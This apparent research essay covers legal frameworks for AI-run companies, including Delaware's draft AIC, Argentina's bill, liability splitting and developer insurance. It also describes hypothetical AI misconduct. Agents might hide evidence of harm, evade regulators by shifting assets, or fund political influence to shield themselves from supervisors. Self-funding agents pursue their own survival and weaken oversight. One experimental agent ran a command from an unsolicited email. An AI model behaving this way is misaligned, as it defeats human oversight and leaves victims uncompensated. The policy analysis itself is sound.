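An AIC has exactly one member and an AI agent as its manager. The agent must keep a signed record of every action it takes. The member can replace the agent or change its training. If the company has no agent, the member must appoint one within 30 days and run the business in the meantime. The company dissolves if it has no member, so the draft rules out Bayern's memberless company.

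The agent therefore manages the company but does not own it. One AIC cannot be the member of another. An AIC could apparently own an ordinary LLC if its stated purpose allowed this. The agent would then control both companies, but the AIC's member would still be the ultimate owner.

The agent's legal powers are also narrower than some supporters suggest. Section 81-702 allows only the member to sue to enforce the company's rights, so an agent would have to persuade its member to sue a supplier. The draft's main author, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, described broader powers, telling the local news site Spotlight Delaware that agents could file and defend lawsuits.

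Section 81-102 requires an AIC to be "adequately capitalized". The AIC must have enough capital for its business and be able to pay its debts on time. It must also hold a minimum amount, set by the Secretary of State, in cash or securities that it can quickly turn into cash. Its total assets must exceed its liabilities plus that minimum. The draft gives no figure or formula for the minimum.

Suppose the minimum is $100,000, and an AIC has $150,000 in cash and owes $30,000. Its assets must exceed $130,000, so it passes. If it then loses $40,000, it is about $20,000 short, and section 81-402 requires the member to pay in that amount.

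Section 81-103 addresses a problem that the judges in Quoine could avoid because a person had chosen B2C2's fallback price. It presumes that both the agent and the company know any fact that the agent possesses or can derive from its abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. If the café that ordered 40 coffee machines at $12 each were an AIC, its agent's note about the pricing error would count as the company's knowledge, and the supplier would have a much better chance of cancelling the sale. Keeping no notes would help the agent little, since it could easily have worked out that the price was wrong.

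But the presumption may go too far. A model trained on much of the internet can work out an enormous number of facts, including some that no human manager would be expected to know. The draft doesn't explain what evidence would overcome the presumption. A company might have to show that its agent could not have worked something out, which is difficult when nobody fully understands what the model can do.

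Under section 81-601, a creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC. The grounds include too little capital, illegal activity, business outside the company's stated purpose and 30 days without an agent. An accident victim may not count as a creditor until a court has upheld their claim.

### A 30-month trial

The draft would allow AICs only within a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial lasting 30 months. Each company would have up to 24 months to complete its test. Applicants would have to show that they can shut the agent down. They could ask for exemptions from state rules and licences, but the agency responsible for a rule could veto any exemption from it. Criminal and consumer-protection laws would still apply in full.

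During the trial, an AIC may test its business only with other organisations, so Luna could sell mugs to a hotel but not to an individual shopper. Before dealing with the AIC, each customer must also be told that the test is temporary, that Delaware does not endorse it, and how to complain.

These rules mostly protect counterparties, not third parties such as a pedestrian hit by an AIC's delivery van. Applicants must describe the risks to third parties, and the committee that approves applications could reject a dangerous plan. But the draft itself excludes only one line of business, banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz conceded that it could but said he did not believe a company would do that.

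The public might find it hard to judge how the trial was going. The records that companies submit would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, and nobody could appeal to a court against the committee's decision to admit a company. The committee would have to publish a final report but could largely decide what to include.

### Does the duty to add capital undo the shield?

Under section 81-303, a member does not owe an AIC's debts merely because it is the member. If the company had enough capital when it acted, nobody can hold the member liable solely because the company was its tool or agent. The member loses this protection if it used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or let the company do business that the member should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. A violation counts as wilful if the person should have known that the law prohibits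 such conduct.

But a large accident could bring this shield into conflict with the duty to add capital. Suppose the AIC with $150,000 in cash and $30,000 of debt causes an accident, and a court awards the victim $10 million. To cover the award, its debt and the $100,000 minimum, the company would need $10.13 million, so it would be $9.98 million short. The member must add whatever capital is necessary to keep the company adequately capitalised, and section 81-403 lets creditors enforce this duty. Read literally, these sections would let the victim make the member pay almost the whole award, and the shield would give the member almost no protection.

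Other parts of the draft suggest that this is unintended. Section 81-303 protects the member from liability for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". It also tests the company's capital at the time of the act that caused the harm, which would have little point if the member had to cover every later shortfall. The member can dissolve the company at any time, and a claimant can then recover from the member only what the member received in the winding-up. Zeberkiewicz compares the member's liability shield to that of any LLC. A court would probably try to preserve the shield, but would have to decide where the duty to add capital stops, because the draft doesn't specify this.

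The answer would affect how much care the member takes. In Shavell's example, worthwhile precautions paid for themselves only if the firm had at least $5 million at stake. On the literal reading, a rich member would have $10 million at stake. On the narrower reading, the member would risk only the capital the law required, so the Secretary of State would have to set the minimum at about $5 million for such a business. A court could also decide that a dangerous business needs more than the minimum, since the draft separately requires "sufficient capital" for what the company does. Judges would then have to decide how much capital is enough, as Keating wanted them to do in the taxi case.

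Even under the literal reading, a victim can collect from the member only if the member has money. During the trial, the member must be a Delaware entity, which could be an LLC whose owners have limited liability. When it applies, the member must prove that it has adequate capital, but the draft does not clearly require it to keep that capital afterwards. If the member went bankrupt, it would stop being the member and the AIC would dissolve.

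A victim might also have to compete with the member for what remains, because the AIC must reimburse the member for many of the costs of being sued as its member. Most remaining claims against a dissolved AIC expire three years after it publishes the required notice, although a court can order it to set money aside for future claims. Many people harmed by DuPont's PFOA would have missed that deadline by decades.

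Still, an AIC would have to meet stricter conditions than an ordinary Delaware LLC, which can follow an AI agent's decisions and protect its owners without minimum capital. Zeberkiewicz expects the chance to test an autonomous company with a liability shield to attract applicants. Applicants might also want the exemptions from state rules, though members of the state's AI committee told Spotlight Delaware that they could not predict which exemptions companies would request.

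### Who is proposing the AIC?

Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay, the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, made the public case for the AIC in an article, and both have a stake in it. Norm Ai sells AI compliance software and leads the public-private partnership developing the framework for companies to use AICs. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* noted these roles when it reported on the article.

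The state has a financial interest too. Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees from companies registered there, about a third of its revenue. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to state revenues. Under the draft, the Secretary of State would chair the committee that admits companies and set the minimum capital. A low minimum would probably attract more companies, but it would leave less money to compensate anyone they harmed.

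Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business whether or not the law provides for it, and that without a legal way to operate in the United States they will move offshore or onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. This is a reasonable concern, since a stablecoin wallet does not need a registered owner. But people who want anonymity are unlikely to apply to a committee, identify themselves and deposit capital, so the scheme would mainly attract companies that courts could already reach.

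The plan was still a draft on November 19, 2026, according to Quinn, and nobody had introduced it in the legislature. Spotlight Delaware expects legislators to take it up in 2027. Because it imposes a tax, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each chamber.

### Argentina's bill

In May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a much broader bill that would replace the 1972 general companies law. According to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026), the bill would let AI agents own and operate a company with no shareholders. The May 28 draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), does not go that far.

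Article 14 creates the "automated company", which uses AI agents or other autonomous software and needs no employees for its ordinary operation. It can take any of the usual company forms, but its name must include the word "Automatizada". It must pay from its own assets for any damage its software causes. Article 14 does not appoint an AI agent as director or set a minimum capital.

Under article 1, a company needs one or more persons to contribute to it. Those persons can be other companies, so a given company doesn't need human shareholders. The bill also lets one single-owner company own another, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. But an AI agent can't be a shareholder in its own name. The bill bans people from posing as owners on someone else's behalf and makes those who do so liable without limit.

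The bill has a separate form for DAOs, which must have a human legal representative for any act that requires a person. The promoter, who sets up the DAO, has unlimited liability, but only for obligations from creating and registering it. If the promoter hired a lawyer to prepare the documents and registration failed, the lawyer could collect from the promoter. Once the DAO is registered, it takes over those obligations and the promoter is released, so someone the DAO harmed a year later could not rely on the promoter's unlimited liability.

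After registration, the representative remains responsible only for harm caused by deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of powers, or breaking the law or the DAO's rules or instructions. Fossaceca's *Algocracia y DAO* recommends compliance measures to avoid such breaches. A representative who followed the rules would owe nothing if the software caused an unexpected loss.

| | Delaware AIC | Argentine automated company | Argentine DAO |
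|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | One member, which must be a Delaware entity during the trial | One or more persons, which can be other companies | Holders whose identities the DAO must verify |
| Who manages it? | An AI agent | The managers required for its type of company, who can rely on software | Software or members, with a human representative |
| How much capital must it have? | At least the minimum set by the Secretary of State | No amount in article 14 | No amount in the articles on DAOs |
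| Who else might have to pay? | The member, if it must add capital or has lost the shield | Owners or controllers, if a court disregards the company | The representative for misconduct, and the promoter for set-up obligations |

In one respect, Argentina's bill would make it easier than Delaware's to hold a company's owners liable. Article 3 would let a court disregard the company if someone uses it to break the law or frustrate the rights of others, even without proof of fraudulent intent. Walkovszky might have had a better chance under that rule, although courts would have to apply it sparingly.

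Article 14 of the bill has no equivalent of Delaware's presumptions about what an agent knew and intended. The most delicate legal question about automated companies, according to Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026), is how to establish intention, responsibility and proof once a business has no human operators.

### Do greater risks justify a separate company?

Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister behind the bill, defended it in the Senate on June 24. He told senators there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Objections about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs also came up in the debate (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*).

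Six days earlier, President Javier Milei had made the government's fuller argument in a reply to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had warned that AI-run companies would leave no clearly accountable human. In Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), Milei argued that greater risk strengthens the case for legal personality, because victims need to know which assets they can claim. He said he would rather have "a net worth against which I can establish claim" than no protection at all.

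Whether a company protects victims better depends on who would pay without it. Suppose an agent causes $1 million of harm. If its user has $2 million and runs the agent directly, a victim with a valid claim can collect in full. If the user instead runs the agent through a company with $50,000, the victim may collect only $50,000. The company helps victims if nobody can find the user, or if the user has less money than the company. A minimum capital requirement or compulsory insurance would strengthen Milei's argument, but article 14 contains neither.

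Milei also sees a tension in Harari's claims. Harari worries that an AI system cannot go to prison, but he also expects it to do everything it can to avoid bankruptcy, which would be like death for it. Milei concludes that an AI system running a company might be more careful than a human executive, who risks only prison.

But an agent trying to avoid bankruptcy won't necessarily obey the law. It might hide evidence of harm if discovery would ruin its company. Losses also changed how agents behaved in the *Claude Coke* simulation. An agent may also survive its company's bankruptcy, since someone could run the same software elsewhere.

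In his warning, Harari cited the Dutch East India Company, which burned the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region. Milei answered that the company could do so because the Dutch state had given it an army and the right to govern, whereas an AI-run company would have to compete with others under the law. The distinction is fair, but companies without armies, such as DuPont, have also caused great harm. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, opposes the plan more broadly and argues that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

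The government has since retreated from fully automated companies. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported on August 20 that the bill was still before the Senate's General Legislation Committee. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that the new version would require someone to be responsible for the automated systems. She spoke of physical persons, but she also described a legal person on the managing body who is competent to control the systems. If another company could fill that role, the change might not guarantee a responsible human. A separate bill in the Chamber of Deputies calls more explicitly for identifiable humans to bear responsibility.

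### US states that bar AI personhood

Several US states have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho barred AI from legal personhood in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and natural features. North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of a "person" in 2023. In 2024, Utah prohibited its public bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI.

These laws would stop an agent from owning a bank account or suing in its own name, but they probably do not apply to an ordinary company that uses software to make its decisions. The company is the legal person, and it was one before it started using AI. If an Idaho bakery's owner lets an agent choose suppliers and set prices, the bakery still owns the ovens and owes the suppliers, and Idaho has not granted the agent legal personhood.

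Making an AI agent the formal manager of a company is harder, because company laws often require a manager to be a "person". A definition of "person" like North Dakota's could therefore prevent an LLC from naming an agent as its manager. Delaware's draft avoids this problem by treating an AI agent as a person for the purpose of managing an AIC. A state with a ban might refuse to create AICs itself, but it would have less reason to refuse to deal with one from Delaware, since the AIC would be a company and its agent would claim no rights of its own.

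A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would go further by barring AI systems from owning property and from serving as officers, directors or managers of any company. It will lapse at the end of 2026, when the legislative session ends, unless it passes first. A company could easily satisfy even this rule on paper by appointing a human manager who approved all the agent's decisions without reading them.

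## Can liability discipline a company that can be copied?

A firm with enough money at stake will pay for worthwhile precautions, so lawmakers might try to make AI-run companies careful by requiring each to hold enough capital. This works less well if an owner can form companies almost for free and run them all on the same software.

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank examines both problems in *Personhood for AI Entities*, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He treats legal personhood for AI as a financial arrangement in which an entity's property is separate from its owner's and the owner is not liable for the entity's debts. He asks when this arrangement still gives people enough reason to prevent harm.

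### Splitting one business among ten companies

In the earlier example, precautions costing $200,000 a year cut the chance of a $10 million accident from 5% to 1%, and a company with $5 million was just willing to pay for them.

Suppose the owner divides the same business and $5 million equally among ten companies. The total risk stays the same, but whichever company causes the accident can lose only $500,000, and the other nine keep their money. The precautions now save the owner just $20,000 (4% of $500,000).

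| How the owner holds the $5 million | Most the owner can lose in one accident | Value of the precautions to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| One company | $5 million | $200,000 |
| Five companies | $1 million | $40,000 |
| Ten companies | $500,000 | $20,000 |

The owner of a single company expects to spend $250,000 a year on precautions and accidents, whether or not they take the precautions, but the owner of ten companies can skip the precautions and expect to lose only $25,000. Human owners have long been able to split a business this way, as Carlton apparently did with his taxis, but someone had to keep the books and run each company. Software could probably do that work for ten companies almost as cheaply as for one.

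Zucca argues that capital requirements for each company become ineffective under these conditions. A regulator could require every company to hold $5 million in capital, or $50 million for ten, but this would exclude many small businesses. If the requirement were instead proportional to a company's size, each of the ten would need only a tenth as much, and splitting would again be profitable. Requiring owners to put several units of business into each company would not help much either, because Zucca finds that companies of a few units preserve most of the protection from liability. In the example, combining the ten companies into five raises the value of precautions only to $40,000.

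The Delaware General Assembly draft sets no limit on how many AICs one owner may form. During the trial, an applicant must apply separately for each innovation, and each approval authorises one AIC, so the committee could question an owner who wanted ten companies for one business. If Delaware later admitted AICs without this review, the owner would pay $10,000 a year in tax for ten companies instead of $1,000 for one. The extra $9,000 would not deter an owner who expected to save $225,000 a year, so the minimum capital requirement would have to be the deterrent.

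### One defect in a thousand companies

Ten companies that run on one AI model might all make the same mistake on the same day, which ten taxi drivers rarely do. Zucca argues that a single defect could cause harm across all the companies at once, which would defeat the usual purpose of insurance.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that all take the precautions in the example. Each has a 1% chance a year of causing $10 million of harm, so a $100,000 premium covers its average cost. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year and collects $100 million to pay for them. With another $100 million in reserve, it could pay for 20 accidents in a year, and there would be more than 20 less than once in 500 years.

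Now suppose the danger comes entirely from a defect in a model that all 1,000 companies use, and the defect has a 1% chance each year of causing accidents at all of them at once. Each company is as risky as before, and the average cost is the same. But in most years the insurer pays nothing, and in a bad year it owes $10 billion. An insurer with $200 million could pay only two cents for each dollar of harm, so it would be judgment-proof itself. Selling more policies would increase the shortfall, because each new customer would add $10 million to what the insurer owes in a bad year.

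A real defect would probably affect only some of the companies, since each would give the model different instructions and tools. But if 5% had accidents, the insurer would owe $500 million. It could reduce its risk by limiting how many customers use any one model. With 100 companies on each of ten unrelated models, the worst single defect would cost $1 billion. The insurer still couldn't pay that, but it would need far less extra capital than if all the companies used the same model.

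### How much should the developer pay?

Zucca concludes that preventing shared defects depends mainly on the developer's incentives, because the companies that use a model usually can't repair it. Under current liability rules, however, the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm.

One reason is that victims struggle to prove who caused the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harm can be hard to trace to a particular design choice, partly because full information about how developers manage risk isn't public. Responsibility may also be divided among the developer, the company that built an application on the model, the business that deployed it and the user.

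Developers have also disputed which laws apply to them. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes two lawsuits brought by parents after teenagers who had used chatbots killed themselves. In one, the chatbot company Character.AI argued that product-liability law did not cover it because it provided a service. In May 2025, a federal judge declined to dismiss the case on that basis. In the other, OpenAI argued that it offered ChatGPT "as is" and that the boy had circumvented its safeguards. Developers can therefore face claims, but neither victims nor developers can be confident of the result.

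Zucca compares the arrangement to securitisation, in which a lender bundles loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. The lender has less reason to check borrowers carefully once other people bear the losses. Senior investors lose money only after the junior investors' money has run out. In Zucca's comparison, the developer is like the lender, and the victims are like the senior investors. The companies that use the model pay first, and the victims bear whatever those companies cannot pay.

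But investors can demand a lower price for a risky loan, and victims cannot.

Rules on securitisation generally make the lender, or another firm behind the deal, keep at least 5% of the risk. Suppose a similar rule made a developer pay 5% of any harm that a company left unpaid, and the developer could make its model safer, cutting each company's annual chance of a $10 million accident from 5% to 1%. A company with $500,000 would leave $9.5 million of the harm unpaid. For each such company, the safer model would save the developer an average of $19,000 a year and the company $20,000. Together they would have a reason to spend only up to $39,000 a year on a change that prevented an average of $400,000 of harm.

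Zucca therefore argues that the developer should bear nearly all the loss the companies can't pay. The developer would then save $380,000 on average, and the company's $20,000 would make up the rest. But that works only if companies can see how safe the model is and will pay more for a safer one. Zucca says that if they can't observe the developer's safety work, the developer should pay for all the harm its defects cause. He notes that the 5% rule has a different purpose, but he uses it to show how far existing practice is from what his theory requires.

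### The 99.5% solvency rule

Making developers liable will not change much if they can't pay either, so Zucca wants them to hold capital to cover damages. European Union regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of staying solvent over a year.

Suppose a developer's only serious risk is a shared defect that has a 0.4% chance a year of causing $10 billion of harm. Because that chance is below 0.5%, the developer could meet the 99.5% standard without holding any capital for the defect. If the developer had $200 million, victims could collect no more than that.

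Halving the chance to 0.2% would prevent an average of $20 million of harm a year. But it wouldn't change the capital requirement, and the developer's own expected loss would fall by only $400,000. The developer would have no financial reason to spend more than that on a safety measure worth $20 million to society.

The same rule would strongly reward a developer for reducing the chance of the $10 billion loss from 0.6% to 0.4%, because the developer would no longer need capital for it. It would also reward a developer for merely claiming the lower figure, since nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart for a kind of failure that has never happened.

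A solvency rule is meant to ensure that an insurer can usually pay its customers. Zucca argues that regulators should also judge capital rules for AI by whether they give people enough reason to prevent harm. In this example, a rule that ignored everything beyond the worst year in 200 would fail that test.

### Companies with nobody to imprison

Zucca's proposals concern money, but the law can also threaten people with prison. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue against granting AI systems either the rights of natural persons, such as humans, or the more practical legal powers of companies. Hoel is a researcher at Bicameral Labs, and Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. They worry that an AI system could obtain a company's powers simply by running one.

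Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre think a "machine corporation," as they call it, could treat fines as a business expense because there would be nobody to imprison. Suppose breaking a rule earns $1 million and carries a 20% chance of a $3 million fine. The expected fine is $600,000, so breaking the rule pays on average. A human manager might still refuse if the penalty also included prison.

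Doubling the fine to $6 million would deter a company able to pay it, but not one with only $500,000 to lose.

Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of machine corporations registered in the Marshall Islands and doing business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group immediately files court challenges, moves assets to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them. A victim who wins in court might find that the company responsible has no assets left.

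Prosecutors could also struggle to prove what such a company intended. Its reasoning might be spread across millions or billions of documents, and some developers are training models to reason in forms that are harder for people to read. Delaware's proposed presumptions about an agent's knowledge and intentions would partly address this problem, but there would still be no person to punish.

AI-run companies might also try to change the rules. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, points out that American companies can already spend money to influence elections, so an AI system running a company could too. It might use this power to protect itself from the people meant to supervise it.

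### Are human-run shell companies any different?

People were using companies to avoid paying their victims long before AI agents existed. The owners in *Teller v Clear Service Co*, for example, divided their taxis among 150 companies. Even when a company has human managers, they may not be punished. DuPont's executives faced little personal risk from their 1984 decision.

The best reply to Hoel and Aguirre is that an AI-run company can still have a responsible owner. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes companies for AI agents that could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, but would themselves belong to someone. Limited liability would not protect an owner who personally used such a company to commit fraud. Courts can sometimes pierce the corporate veil, and creditors can often reverse transfers made to keep money from them. Governments can also dissolve companies, and *AI Rights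 with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that this power already provides an off-switch for AI-run corporations because the state created them.

This reply is convincing when a person sets up the scheme and collects the profits, but less so when the owner only tells an agent to maximise profit and the agent itself decides to form new companies and move the money. The owner might then benefit without knowing enough to be guilty of fraud. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that legal personhood for AI could let people hide behind "synthetic fronts".

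Dissolving companies one at a time could also be too slow, because a court might take months to dissolve one while an agent might form another in a day. Agent-run companies therefore differ from human-run shell companies mainly in speed, cost and evidence, but each of these affects how often somebody will try the scheme and how often a court can stop it.

### Pooling the companies' assets

Zucca proposes to remedy splitting by adding together the liabilities of companies under common control. If a victim could collect from all ten companies in the example, the owner would again have $5 million at stake and a reason to spend $200,000 on precautions. Walkovszky wanted something similar when he sued all ten taxi companies.

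Pooling liability across companies under common control puts honest owners at risk. Someone who owns a bakery and a lorry company might lose the bakery after a lorry crash. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by pooling only companies in the same line of business, or only claims by third parties who had no chance to negotiate. They would also have to define common control. Two strangers don't control each other's companies just because they use the same AI model, but one owner could try to pose as two strangers to avoid pooling.

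Delaware's draft contains no pooling rule. It bars an AIC from paying money to its member if the payment would leave the company without adequate capital, and a member who knowingly accepts such a payment is liable to return the excess. But the draft defines these payments as transfers to the member, so moving the money to another AIC with the same member seems to fall outside the rule. Other laws against cheating creditors could still apply.

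Even perfect pooling would not ensure full compensation for victims of a shared defect. If one defect caused accidents at all ten companies, victims with $100 million in claims would have to share $5 million.

### Developer liability and insurance

Developer liability could hold the developer responsible for a defect that copies share, but a court would still have to decide what counts as a defect. This liability would be hardest to apply to models that anyone can download and change, because the original developer might be in another country, have little money, or blame someone else's changes for the accident.

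*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes liability rules modelled on those for nuclear power, to cover disasters caused by the most advanced AI models. The developer would be strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could make claims only against the developer. The law would cap the total it could owe. The paper argues that a cap and fewer lawsuits would make the risk easier to insure.

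This conflicts with Zucca's requirement that the developer bear nearly all the unpaid harm. If a cap of $2 billion applied to a $10 billion disaster, the developer's incentive to prevent it would be only a fifth as strong. The 2024 paper replies that a developer can never pay more than it has, so its liability is limited anyway. That is true of a developer with $2 billion, but the cap would weaken the incentive of a richer one. Exclusive liability would also mean that companies using the model wouldn't have to pay for a disaster, even if they had used it carelessly. The proposal limits that danger by applying only to catastrophes.

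Compulsory insurance would work best if insurers inspected the models. A $1 million inspection of a model that 1,000 companies use would cost $1,000 per company, whereas 1,000 businesses with different human managers would each need their own inspection. This saving would partly offset the difficulty of paying for losses when many companies share a model. But insurers would need access to the developer's private information, and an insurer with only $200 million to lose would have little reason to worry about harm beyond that amount. Government cover could pay for more of the victims' losses, but the developer would have less at stake unless the government charged for the risk.

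Delaware's draft lets an AIC insure its member against liability connected with that role, but does not require the AIC to buy any insurance. Most victims would therefore depend mainly on the minimum capital for compensation, unless a court made the member add more.

### A registry and a responsible human

Hoel and Aguirre propose a national registry in which every AI agent has an identifier, like a car's number plate, that links it to a human supervisor. A registry could help victims find the person behind an agent and the other companies that person controls, though it would not provide any money for victims. Delaware's draft requires each AIC to name its member in a public filing. That would reveal sister companies with the same member, but an owner could form a separate LLC to own each one. The registry would have to trace the owners of those LLCs as well.

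Foreign companies are harder to cover. Hoel and Aguirre suggest that the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering, could help cut machine corporations off from banks. Those corporations could still pay with stablecoins until an issuer froze their tokens. Hoel and Aguirre say they have not worked out how far one country could go in restricting companies formed in another.

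They demand that every company have a responsible person, which would restore a threat of punishment that capital rules cannot provide. Blycha and colleagues also connect punishment to human responsibility, but they start from AI systems, which have neither human-like bodies nor feelings through which punishment could enforce the law. The law therefore traces the systems' actions back to legal persons and ultimately to humans.

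A paid stand-in would weaken this remedy, but the law could also cover people who aren't named on the form. Australia's Corporations Act, which Blycha and colleagues cite, counts as an officer anyone who takes part in a corporation's decisions or can significantly affect its finances. A similar rule could cover whoever gives an AI-run company its instructions, even if someone else signs the documents.

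Delaware's draft provides for a human "member representative". The company must give this person's contact details to its registered agent, the firm that receives legal papers for it. But the draft does not make the representative responsible for the company's conduct, and the representative could be easy to contact but have no power to stop the AI agent.

Lawmakers would also have to decide what the responsible person can be punished for. If the person could go to prison for anything the agent did, few careful people would take the job. If punishment required proof that the person knew about the crime, the person would be safer not knowing what the agent did. A duty to check the agent's work and stop it when necessary would avoid both problems, but only if the person had enough time to carry it out. Someone who worked 2,000 hours a year and supervised 1,000 companies would have two hours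 a year for each.

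## Does earning money make an AI agent harder to refuse?

An AI agent funded by someone else stops running when that person stops paying. An agent with its own income can try another supplier, buy more computing power or wait for better terms. Several projects have tried to build agents that cover their own costs, but these have earned very little, and people have paid most of the agents' bills.

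### From income to independence

Suppose an agent costs $15 a day to run and earns $20 a day from customers. If it saves the difference, it has $450 after 90 days. That is enough to run for 30 days with no customers, so a boycott would have to last a month to stop it.

Money also changes what other people lose by refusing. A hosting company loses almost nothing by dropping a customer who pays $15 a day, so one complaint may be enough to make it do so. If the customer pays $1 million a month, the company has reason to investigate slowly and accept excuses. Workers and suppliers who depend on an agent's payments have a similar reason to defend it. The agent could also spend money on lawyers, advertising or, as Hoel worries, elections, and so influence people who never trade with it.

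Some researchers want agents to become independent. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes an economy in which agents sell services for cryptocurrency and use it to rent processors and buy electricity, so that no human has to pay for their upkeep. Xu argues that agents remain tools as long as they need people to hold their accounts. The paper offers no evidence that agents can earn enough to cover their costs.

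### Agents that pay for their own computing

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most informative test. In March 2026, researchers in Japan started six agents on the open internet and gave them no task except to keep themselves running. Each call to an AI model reduced an agent's budget, and an agent that spent everything would stop. They began with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep running before the money ran out. From May 9, the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day.

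In June a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by one of the agents, sami. Masumori and colleagues call this the first income an agent earned outside any task they had assigned. The $5 would cover eight hours of the allowance. The agent's blog post, samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, reports a $30 daily budget and one paid job, building a bot for a client for $50. The researchers may have left that job out because they had assigned it, or the agent's account may be wrong. Even by the blog's figures, sami earned only about 2% of what it cost to run.

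The researchers also did much of the work that kept the agents running, including creating accounts, repairing faults and making changes the agents asked for. They had also removed an instruction in the underlying software that told agents not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources, so the agents' efforts to survive partly reflect that choice. Masumori and colleagues saw no attempts to seize resources or get around the limits, but they were monitoring the agents and could halt any of them.

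The agents struggled with websites that required a phone number or tested whether the visitor was human. AI Village's *Season 1 Recap* describes similar trouble in 2025, when a group of agents raised $2,000 for charity. Reddit suspended one of them, and the agents running on Claude refused to tick a box labeled "I am not a robot".

The OpenLife agents were also poor at finding work. Masumori and colleagues observed that a model that is good at solving the problems it is given is much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep it running. The agents ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and newer models might earn more.

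Automaton, released in February 2026 by a project called Conway, also requires an agent to earn money to keep running, and does so more directly. The software tracks its wallet balance, spends less when the balance is low and stops at zero. Its founder announced it as the first AI that "earns its existence". A companion service, Conway Cloud, sells computing power for stablecoins without requiring an account or identity check. Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, noted that nobody had verified whether the service works at a meaningful scale. People are still involved here too, since the instructions from Conway Research have a human write the agent's first prompt, and the founder bought the servers.

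Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that self-funding agents lengthen the feedback loop between people and AI. A principal who pays an agent's bill each month has a regular occasion to ask what it has been doing, and loses that occasion when the agent pays its own bill, even if the principal could still switch it off.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes another project, which charges a blockchain agent for every cycle it runs and stops the agent if its account falls too low. A patron had previously paid the agent's bills, and the paper lists a self-supporting agent as something not yet achieved.

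### Wallets, tokens and tiny payments

Giving an AI agent a wallet is much easier than getting it to earn money. In February 2026 Coinbase released a tool to "give any agent a wallet". In *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material*, the writer Molly White responded with a mock instruction telling such agents to send her all their assets. Agents can in fact act on messages from strangers too readily. One OpenLife agent accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender.

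*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a wallet automates an agent's payments but doesn't make the agent autonomous, because whoever runs the servers can still shut them down.

Some agents have attracted large sums from speculators. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) examines cryptocurrency projects that claim to use AI for investing. Many sell tokens to the public, and these tokens were once worth more than $3 billion in total. The agents held far less. At the end of November 2025, the trading agent Eliza managed $138,957, and Truth Terminal, an agent linked to a token called GOAT, had $17,485.

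Of ten projects that Yu and colleagues examined closely, only three traded with pooled money. Even where the trades were public, the researchers could not tell whether an agent or a person had made them. In a separate sample, 11 funds kept more than $30 million in paper gains while token holders lost $191.7 million overall.

Speculators were mostly betting that a token's price would rise, so the people behind an agent could raise money without satisfying any customers. The mechanism Klein and Leffler describe offers little protection there, because it relies on buyers who return for more of the same product. If speculators lose heavily, the next token should at least be harder to sell.

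Payments for actual services are tiny. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.64 million x402 payments over 30 days last summer on Base, a blockchain network. They were worth $639,049, or about 5.5 cents each. The 84,314 sellers received an average of $7.58. If an agent costs $15 a day to run, that average would cover half a day, and the whole sum would support about 1,400 agents for the month. A few sellers may have earned much more than the average, but many may not have been agents.

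### Agents that hire people

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, promises to let AI agents hire people for physical work the agents cannot do. Its page *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

The profiles show how many people are willing to work but give little indication of how much work there is. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found 303 active listings on February 20, when the site claimed 539,000 workers, or about 1,800 per listing. A Wired reporter offered his services at $20 an hour and received no messages, according to Futurism's *Boss Moves*.

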